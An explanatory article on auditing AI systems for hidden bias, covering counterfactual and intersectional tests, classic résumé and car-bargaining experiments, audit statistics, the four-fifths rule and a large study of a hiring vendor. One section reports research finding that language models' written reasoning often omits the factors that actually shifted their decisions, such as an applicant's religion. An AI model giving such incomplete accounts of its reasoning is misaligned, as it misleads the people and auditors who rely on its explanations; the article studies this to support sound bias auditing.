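# Detecting hidden bias in AI systems: counterfactual and intersectional auditing

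## Bias, audits and the basic measurements

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats some groups of people differently from others. Employers use such systems to screen job applications, lenders to score borrowers and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Many of these systems are now language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. Some differences between groups are visible in organisations' records, but finding others requires a test designed for the purpose.

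Auditors usually look for hidden bias with a counterfactual test, in which they give the system two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as a job applicant's sex, and compare the outputs. In an intersectional audit, they examine results for people who share two or more attributes, such as Black women over 50. A system can reject women and men at equal rates, and Black and White applicants at equal rates, yet still reject Black women more often than White women or Black men.

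### What "bias" means

For an auditor, bias is a systematic difference in a system's outputs linked to an attribute. Whether the difference is unfair is a separate question, though everyday English uses "bias" for both. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) illustrate the distinction with a die weighted towards six. A gambler who secretly plays with the die is cheating, but students who build the same die because their teacher challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible, by any means, wrong nobody. An audit can measure a system's bias, but judging whether it is unfair requires other facts, such as what the system is for and who agreed to its use. For example, a model that predicts a higher risk of heart disease for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds is biased by age in the measuring sense, but doctors would want its predictions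 to differ by age.

American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination, and both can occur in software. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or religion that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Disparate impact means applying a rule that never mentions the attribute but disadvantages one group more than others. The standard American case is the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in Griggs v. Duke Power, which concerned an employer's demand for high-school diplomas and test scores. A rule can also have this effect through a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that is not protected but carries information about a protected attribute.

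Emory and Grossman describe disparate treatment as intentional, but Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) point out in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that American courts can infer intent from the difference in treatment itself. They add that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment whatever the motive, including dislike or a guess about productivity. An auditor can therefore test an AI system without establishing a motive, by checking whether changing the attribute changes the decision.

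Counterfactual tests can miss disparate impact. Suppose a résumé screener ignores names and rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment. It will pass any test that swaps a man's name for a woman's, but it may still reject far more women. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns readers not to treat a passed test as a certificate of fairness.

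### Auditors and their access

Almost anyone can carry out an audit. *AI Auditing*, a university lecture by Head and Metaxa (2026), lists regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics, consulting firms, and ordinary users who notice a pattern and compare their experiences. Companies also audit their own products. Before starting, an auditor has to choose an attribute, a topic and a system, such as sex, hiring and one particular model.

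What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. Many audits have only black-box access, which lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, as any customer could. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's internals. In a language model, these are the numbers set by training and the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer.

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats. A hiring decision is therefore just the word "interview" or "reject" generated after a résumé. The software usually picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same résumé can get different verdicts on two runs. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change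 the verdict when the top options are almost equally probable. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give the answer.

### Field experiments on people

The black-box method, which tests decision-makers without seeing how they decide, is much older than AI. Head and Metaxa recount that activists in the 1940s visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. After American and British laws banned housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent teams to apply in person for homes, jobs and services. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the method to study how minority home buyers and renters were treated. Later researchers replaced in-person visits with letters and faxes, then with online applications, and from about 2010 they applied the method to algorithms. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney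 found that Google was 25% more likely to show adverts suggesting an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding ones.

Bias audits still follow the design of two older experiments. In one of them, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to bargain for 306 cars at 153 dealerships around Chicago. Each pair of testers consisted of a White man and either a White woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other. The researchers took great care to make the testers alike. All were 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of education after high school, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They spent two days memorising a script that fixed even the size of their counteroffers. Nobody told them that the study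 concerned discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer.

Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for White men, and about $410 higher for Black women. Offers to White women were $92 higher than those to White men, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Dealers' first offers to Black men were already about $935 higher, and the gap widened during bargaining because Black men won the smallest concessions.

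Only five of the testers were Black men, and they made just 40 of the 306 visits, so part of the gap could reflect those five individuals. Ayres and Siegelman thought stray differences between testers could not plausibly explain gaps of this size, which is probably right for the $1,100 gap. Household survey data on cars that Americans actually bought are harder to reconcile with the result, because they show no racial gap in the average markup, only a wider spread among minority buyers. Both findings can be true, because real buyers choose their dealers and can walk away, while the testers followed a script at dealerships picked at random. An audit measures how a decision-maker responds to a controlled approach, which can differ from the average outcome for real people.

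With written applications, the tester's manner cannot affect the result. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and within each pair they randomly assigned one a distinctively White name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and the other a distinctively Black name (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records, tested them on passers-by in Chicago, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not read as Black.

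Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This difference can be described as a gap of 3.2 percentage points, a callback rate 50% higher for White-sounding names, or an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.67. These descriptions are all correct but give different impressions, so it helps to know the two underlying rates in any audit. Better credentials also helped applicants with Black-sounding names less. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. In 88% of cases the employer treated both groups alike, nearly always by calling nobody, while 8.4% of employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured those with Black-sounding names.

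No employer in this experiment saw the same résumé under two names, which would have revealed the experiment. Random assignment made the two groups comparable only on average. An auditor of a language model can make a closer comparison by sending the same document in two separate sessions, changing only the name.

The gap was smaller in the largest experiment of this type, in which Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names. The researchers suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and that their higher overall reply rate, 24%, shrinks the proportional gap. Men and women did equally well overall, but this average hid bias at individual companies, some of which favoured men and others women.

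### What a name signals

Résumé experiments measure how employers respond to names, so attributing that response to race requires a further argument. Simonsohn (2015), in *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, objects that names also correlate with income, age, location and religion, so the people being compared may differ in all of those ways. An employer who passes over Lakisha might be reacting to her presumed race or to an assumption that she grew up poor.

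Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated the objection that employers were reacting to social class, and tested it. If the objection were right, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. Within each race and sex they drew fewer, though the correlation was never strong enough to rule out chance. The test is less reassuring than it looks because each group contained only nine names, too few to detect anything but a very strong link. Birth records also show who has a name, which may not match what an employer imagines on reading it.

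Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people what they inferred about a person from their name, using 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents thought people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Stating the person's education did not remove the gap in perceived class between Black and White names, although an Ivy League degree narrowed it considerably.

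Names also signal race unevenly. In New York birth records, about 92% of the children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers have some college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black when educated Black mothers favour it. Fewer than one in five of the 89 name-based audits he collected had checked how people perceived the names. Differences like these might help explain why experiments disagree. In *Greg vs. Jamal*, Simonsohn (2016) asks why a résumé audit that Deming and colleagues published that year did not reproduce the 2004 result.

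The callback gap remains, and rejecting someone for sounding poor is still unacceptable, but the gap supports a narrower claim. An auditor who swaps one pair of names has measured the effect of that pair. To say much about race, the auditor needs many names and some check on the class they suggest. Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can vary race while holding everything else about a person fixed.

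### Telling a difference from chance

Every audit works from a sample, and samples vary by luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeats of the study. For two rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of size n₁ and n₂, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 2,435 résumés under each kind of name, so the confidence interval for their 3.2-point gap runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points, well above zero.

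A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the attribute made no difference. For male names alone, the callback gap was 3.04 points, close to the overall figure, but it came from only 1,124 résumés and had a p-value of 0.0513. If names had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that big about five times in a hundred. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one narrowly falls short. It would be a mistake to conclude that employers discriminate against Black women but not Black men. Nor is 0.0513 the probability that employers are unbiased, though people very often misread p-values that way.

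The male sample is small, so the test has low statistical power (the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it is real). If the true callback rates for men are the observed 8.87% and 5.83%, an experiment with about 560 résumés per group would reach significance only half the time. An auditor would need roughly 1,150 per group to raise the power to 80%, a common target. A null result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Among women applying for sales jobs, for example, the gap was 1.5 percentage points with a p-value of 0.35, and the confidence interval of −1.7 to 4.8 points is consistent with both no bias and a bias larger than the overall one.

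These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. Four résumés sent to the same recruiter are not quite independent, and Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their main result held after adjusting for this. Repeated runs of one prompt through the same model need the same check.

Testing many groups creates the opposite danger. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real bias anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which holds the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that one should expect to be false. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, finds the highest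 rank that passes, and reports that result and every one above it in the list. An invented audit of five subgroups shows the difference:

| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05? | Bonferroni limit | Passes? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | yes | 0.01 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | yes | 0.01 | no | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | yes | 0.01 | no | 0.03 | yes |
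| 4 | 0.045 | yes | 0.01 | no | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | no | 0.01 | no | 0.05 | no |

Without a correction, the auditor would report four biased subgroups. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three, and Bonferroni leaves one. Bonferroni suits an audit in which even one false accusation would do serious harm, but it reduces statistical power and can miss real differences when there are dozens of subgroups.

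Kline and colleagues faced this problem with their 108 companies. If none of them had discriminated, a plain 0.05 threshold would still have flagged about five. Using a related method that also controls the false discovery rate at 5%, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with about one of the 23 expected to be a mistake. The same method identified one company as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women.

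## Observable and hidden forms of bias

No classification of AI bias is standard, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has defined "bias" in at least two ways. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, quote an ISO definition of bias as the degree to which a value departs from the truth. Emory and Grossman quote another, which is close to the auditor's sense of a systematic difference. A model that predicts loan defaults perfectly has no bias in the first sense, but if it approves fewer women than men, it still treats the two groups differently.

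### Classification by source

Writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz and colleagues sort biases by source. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, which can favour one group even when no one is consciously prejudiced. Statistical bias comes from technical errors, such as training a model on data from people unlike those it will assess. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system. For example, recruiters may stop checking its recommendations. NIST's chart lists about 50 biases under these three headings.

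Other schemes also classify bias by source but use different categories. Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes one that Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. It has three categories: preexisting bias, which comes from society; technical bias, which comes from the limits of the technology; and emergent bias, which arises in use. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) divides bias into four families: historical bias, bias in selecting and measuring data, bias from the way an algorithm optimises, and feedback bias, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later receives.

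A single case can belong to several of these families. Ahmad and colleagues describe a health-risk score that used past spending to estimate medical need. The score underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The unequal spending is historical bias, and using spending to measure need is measurement bias. Knowing the source of a bias helps a developer choose a repair, but it is less useful to an auditor starting an audit, who does not yet know whether there is a gap or what caused it.

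### Explicit, overt and stated bias

Three other pairs of terms are common in research on language models, and they overlap confusingly. The distinction between explicit and implicit bias comes from psychology, where explicit attitudes are roughly those people report when asked, and implicit attitudes are those indirect tasks reveal. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They found that some models that pass direct tests of bias still associate social groups with stereotypes.

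Whether a language model's bias counts as explicit or implicit depends on the test, and researchers disagree on which feature of the test matters. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) calls bias explicit if a direct question reveals it and implicit if an indirect method does. The researchers warn that this need not match the psychological difference between controlled and automatic thought. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead calls bias explicit if the prompt names the person's group and implicit if the prompt only hints at it. Suppose an auditor asks a model to sort the words "salary" and "kitchen" between "men" and "women". A stereotyped answer would be implicit bias by the first definition because the task is indirect, but explicit bias by the second because the prompt names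 both groups.

Overt and covert bias also differ in whether the input names a group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's racism overt when the text names African Americans, and covert when the text only implies the speaker's race through African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. GPT-4, the newest model tested, mostly associated favourable adjectives with African Americans when they were named, but unfavourable ones with speakers of the dialect.

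Other researchers use "covert" differently. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), covert political bias means slanted rhetoric and style in answers that don't openly state an opinion. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) uses "covert" and "implicit" interchangeably. Comparing two studies of covert bias therefore requires checking what each one varied.

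Whether a bias is stated or unstated depends on the model's output. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an unverbalized bias by two conditions. First, changing a factor must shift the model's decisions in one direction more than the other, by a statistically significant amount. Second, the model must rarely cite that factor as a reason in the cases where its decision changes; the researchers set the limit at 30%. A remark that the factor did not matter also counts as citing it. The model need not be concealing anything on purpose.

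A bias can be overt, in that the attribute behind it appears in the input, and still go unstated in the model's reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. The applications named the religion, but the model usually did not cite it in its reasoning.

### Six forms of hidden bias

Classifying biases by the evidence needed to detect them is more practical than calling them "implicit" or "systemic", because an auditor who knows only those terms still has to work out what evidence to look for. An auditor can detect observable bias from recorded outcomes with group labels, or from explicit statements in a model's output. For example, anyone with a lender's files can compare approval rates for men and women if the files list each applicant's sex and the decision, and a transcript is enough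 to show bias if it includes a hiring chatbot telling a recruiter that it prefers younger candidates.

Hidden bias requires a designed test or further data. It takes six forms, and one system can have several of them.

An audit that combines different kinds of decisions can miss a bias in one of them. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for car loans, but 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for mortgages. Overall it approves 60% of each sex, yet a woman who applies for a mortgage is a third less likely than a man to be approved. Auditors can easily find this difference by comparing approval rates for each product separately, provided that the records show which product each person applied for.

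A bias can also be confined to a combination of attributes. For example, a résumé screener might select 30% of women under 50 and 10% of older women, but 10% of men under 50 and 30% of older men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 20% for each sex and each age group. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but an average can also hide a low selection rate in a small subgroup. If older women are a tenth of female applicants, cutting their selection rate from 20% to 10% lowers the rate for all women only from 20% to 19%.

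A proxy can carry a bias that nobody can calculate when group membership has not been recorded. For example, a lender that never asks about race might use a model that gives lower scores to applicants from postcodes where most residents are Black. The lender can see approval rates by postcode but not by race. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that leaving protected attributes out of a model does not solve this problem, because a system can infer them from other data, such as browsing history. An auditor has to obtain the missing labels, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) lists methods for doing so: asking people directly, assigning them to groups based on observable features, and predicting their groups statistically.

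A model may show no bias when the input names a group but show bias when the input implies it. Suppose a hiring model gives a cover letter the same score whether or not the applicant mentions that she is Black. When she rewrites the letter in African American English, keeping the content the same, her score falls. A test that only swaps racial labels could miss this bias, even if the auditor had perfect records of every applicant's race. The problem persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues studied. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), when questions didn't give enough information to determine the answer, all eight open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) showed more bias if the questions implied a group than if they named it.

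The model's stated reasons can also leave a bias out. Suppose a model rejects an applicant who graduated in 1988, citing her thin management experience. An auditor changes only the year, to 2008, and the model recommends an interview, describing the same experience as solid. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so reading more of them would do little to reveal the bias. The unstated factor need not be a protected attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues also found models responding to the formality of an applicant's writing.

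Finally, a bias can appear only once a system is in use. A bank might test its loan model on short, complete application forms and find no gap in approval rates between men and women. Once the model is running, staff also paste in their notes from phone calls, and the model starts to approve fewer women. Even if the format stays the same, the people in a test may differ from the real applicants. Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025) proved in *P2NIA* that the error in an outside auditor's fairness estimate can grow in proportion to the statistical distance between the test inputs and the real population.

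Some unfair treatment falls outside all six forms. An online assessment might shut out a blind applicant even though disabled applicants as a group pass at the usual rate. American disability law has a separate category, "screen out", for such claims, and Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues caution that comparing groups may not detect these cases. The chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* gives an older example. In the 1950s, the system that matched American medical graduates with hospitals did not let couples accurately express a preference for places near each other. None of the chapter's tests could detect this, because the problem arose from the relationship between two applicants.

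### How access changes what is hidden

Whether a bias is hidden depends on what data the auditor has. For example, a bank can check whether men and women with the same predicted risk default at the same rate. An outside researcher who sees only the bank's decisions and the repayments cannot do this, because the predicted risks are missing. If the bank shares its predictions, the bias becomes observable to the researcher without any change to the model.

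Even when a vendor has the data to detect bias, pooling results across jobs can hide it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million job applications that algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, had screened between 2018 and 2022. These outcomes were visible to the vendor but not to outsiders. The vendor's own researchers had earlier pooled all the jobs together and reported no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants (a selection rate significantly below four-fifths of the most selected group's).

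Some forms of bias are hidden even from insiders. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot directly calculate how often it turns away good borrowers from each group. An employer using the screening vendor pymetrics could see its own applicants' results, but not whether the same people were failing the screening at every other employer that used it.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives a mathematical parallel, although it concerns the biases of people who use AI systems, not bias between groups. In its simulations, an observer who saw only an agent's actions could do no better than chance at identifying which of two biases the agent had, even after 800 steps. An observer who also saw the payoffs could learn from them. In many audits, too, more data of the same type does not help. A million more loan decisions without group labels, for example,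 will not reveal a racial gap.

An audit that finds no bias is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says what they had access to. Each form of hidden bias calls for particular evidence, and an auditor who skips the matching method risks a particular mistake:

| Form of hidden bias | Data or access needed | Method that detects it | Mistake if skipped | Section with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
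| Averaged away when unlike decisions are pooled | Outcomes with group labels, plus the job, product or branch for each decision | Separate selection rates for each job, product or branch | Clearing a system because opposite gaps cancel out | Comparing recorded outcomes between groups |
| Confined to a combination of attributes | Several attributes for each person, and enough people in each subgroup | Comparison of subgroups, with a correction for multiple tests | Clearing a system on sex and race separately when it disadvantages Black women | Testing combinations of attributes |
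| Carried by proxies while group labels are missing | Outcomes, plus self-reported or estimated group membership | Comparison using the new labels, with an allowance for errors in them | Treating a lack of labels as a lack of bias | Auditing when group membership is not recorded |
| Absent when a group is named, present when it is implied | Black-box access, and texts that signal a group without naming it | Indirect tests, such as the same message in two dialects | Taking favourable statements about a group as proof of equal treatment | Indirect tests for bias a model does not express openly |
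| Absent from the model's stated reasons | Black-box access, including the model's written reasoning | Paired tests, then a check of whether the reasoning cites the factor that changed the decision | Accepting the model's explanation as complete | Running a paired test and separating bias from noise; Checking whether test results hold in real use |
| Absent in the test, present in use | Real inputs, settings and outcomes from the working system | Tests on real inputs, and monitoring after launch | Assuming that a clean test result holds under different conditions | Checking whether test results hold in real use |

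## Comparing recorded outcomes between groups

An organisation that records each decision and each person's group has enough data to look for observable bias. An auditor compares how often each group receives the favourable decision and checks whether chance could explain any difference. If later events show which decisions were right, the auditor can also compare the groups' error rates. The result depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to count.

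### Fixing the decision and the population

Hiring usually involves several decisions. Software recommends some applicants, a recruiter interviews some of those, and a manager picks one. An audit of the software should count its recommendations, because the recruiter and manager can increase or offset its bias.

If the software produces a score, the auditor also needs the cut-off that employers apply. In their study of the screening vendor pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues counted an applicant as recommended if the score was above 0.5, but some of the vendor's clients saw three categories or five bands instead. Two groups can score above 0.5 equally often while one rarely reaches the top band, which matters if recruiters consider only applicants in that band.

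The population is everyone the system could have selected. The auditor must decide how to handle duplicates, unfinished applications and people who applied more than once. In the pymetrics records, 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, but 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. These two measures are easy to confuse. The researchers' own plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

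### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number considered. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a screener selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

American regulators have long compared this ratio with 0.8. The benchmark comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally does not.

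A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If a test fails the rule, the employer can still defend it with evidence that it measures or predicts ability to do the job. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

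The ratio of approval rates can hide a large disparity in rejections when nearly everyone is approved. If a system approves 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, yet people in the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected. When hardly anyone is approved, a small gap can fail the rule. Approval rates of 2% and 1.5% differ by only half a percentage point, but their ratio is 0.75.

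The rule is now losing its official standing. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded in June that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal outcomes could make an employer liable whatever its likely intent. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) puts the vote at 2–1 and reports that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. Before the vote, the EEOC said in a notice quoted by the National Law Review that rescission would not affect how other agencies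 apply the Guidelines. Auditors can still use the ratio to describe the size of a gap, whatever its legal force.

### Checking the gap against chance

The impact ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose a screener selects 8 of 10 men and 6 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.875. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of AI agents, warns that small samples can easily produce ratios below the threshold. One of its 34 comparisons did so. Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50% of job candidates whose names suggested White men and 64.6% of those whose names suggested Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The model's scores differed in the same direction by more than chance would explain. But the researchers used only 24 invented profiles and treat the ratio as a screening statistic, not as proof of adverse impact in a working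 system.

The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the auditor first calculates the overall selection rate

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

and then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The bottom of the fraction is the typical gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. For the 8 men and 6 women, z is about 1, so luck could easily produce a gap this large. The formula is only approximate for groups this small. A better choice is Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities by counting the possible outcomes.

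Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a system selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8 but the ratio is 0.96. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

### Comparing error rates

Selection rates don't measure whether the system chose the right people. If the auditor can find out who should have been selected, they can calculate two more rates. The true positive rate is the share of deserving people whom the system selected, and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving people whom it selected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the equal opportunity difference as the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the privileged group's. A value of −0.10 means that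 the system misses ten more of every hundred deserving people in the disadvantaged group than in the privileged group.

This comparison requires true outcomes for everyone, including people the system turned down. A hospital that eventually diagnoses all its patients has these outcomes, but a lender knows only whether the borrowers it approved repaid. The recorded outcome must also be a fair measure of the thing that matters. One health-risk score used past spending to measure medical need, but spending was not a fair measure of need.

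Different measures can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose a model chooses patients for a scan, and doctors later establish who was ill:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who were ill | 400 | 200 |
| Ill patients selected | 300 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
| Healthy patients selected | 60 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 36% | 23% |
| Share of selected patients who were ill | 83% | 65% |

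The model's error rates are identical for the two groups. However, group B's impact ratio is 0.64, and patients selected from group B are about twice as likely as those selected from the other group to have been scanned unnecessarily.

No amount of engineering removes this conflict. If b is the share of a group that is ill, the group's selection rate is

(true positive rate × b) + (false positive rate × (1 − b))

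When two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates therefore differ by the gap between the true and false positive rates multiplied by the difference in the groups' illness rates. Here that is 0.65 × 0.20, or 13 percentage points. The difference disappears only if both groups have the same illness rate, or if the model selects healthy and ill patients equally often and so can't tell them apart.

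So the hospital can equalise selection rates only by accepting unequal error rates. An auditor has to state which measure matters for the decision, preferably before seeing the results. If the main harm is a missed illness, the true positive rate is the natural choice.

### How pooling hides bias

Auditors often combine several jobs to get a larger sample, which can conceal a bias or even reverse it. Suppose one system screens applicants for two jobs:

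| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.625 for Y |
| Both jobs | 320 of 600 (53.3%) | 370 of 600 (61.7%) | 0.86 for X |

Job 1 has the same selection rate for both groups, but in job 2 the rate for Y applicants is less than two-thirds of the rate for X. The overall selection rate among the 600 applicants for job 2 is 0.35, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.041. The actual gap is 0.15, which gives a z of about 3.6. When the two jobs are combined, group Y appears to be favoured and the ratio passes the four-fifths rule, because two-thirds of Y applicants applied for job 1, which is easier to get.

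Pooling can also create a false alarm. If the selection rate for job 2 had been 25% in each group, neither job would show a difference, but the combined rates would be 43.3% for X and 61.7% for Y, an impact ratio of 0.70 against group X.

An auditor can calculate one overall figure without pooling applicants across jobs. If group membership made no difference, the system would select about 320 Y applicants for job 1 and about 70 for job 2, or 390 in total. It selected 370. The Mantel-Haenszel test compares this shortfall of 20 with the variation expected by chance within each job, and here it gives a z of about 2.8 against group Y. Opposite biases in different jobs can still cancel in this test, so the job-by-job results are still needed.

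Splitting the data leaves smaller samples, which have less statistical power. When an employer has too few applicants, the EEOC Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from other places that used the same procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". That condition is a sensible limit on pooling data in general.

The Guidelines are less strict about pooling results across the stages of one hiring process. Under their "bottom line" provision, if the whole process shows no adverse impact, agencies ordinarily do not expect the employer to examine each step. A résumé screener that favours men could therefore go unexamined if interviewers then favoured women.

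### Four million screened applications

The pymetrics study is a large real-world example of the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reviewing their applications, given that the average position drew about 2,400 applications.

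Combined across all positions, every racial group's rate passed the four-fifths rule. The Black rate was 52.5% and the White rate 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had given their race:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
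| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The corrected figures are safer for judging how common the problem was, because small groups produce erratic ratios and comparing each group with whichever group did best in that position makes gaps look larger. But the same statistical problems affected the figures for Hispanic applicants, who were slightly fewer than Black applicants, and the correction removed almost all of their flags. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result for Black applicants.

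Black applicants faced adverse impact in a larger share of positions, but more Asian applications were affected because Asian applicants submitted about 115,000, compared with 40,000 from Black applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 29,300 more Asian and 11,500 more Black applications would have been recommended. Sex made much less difference. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men.

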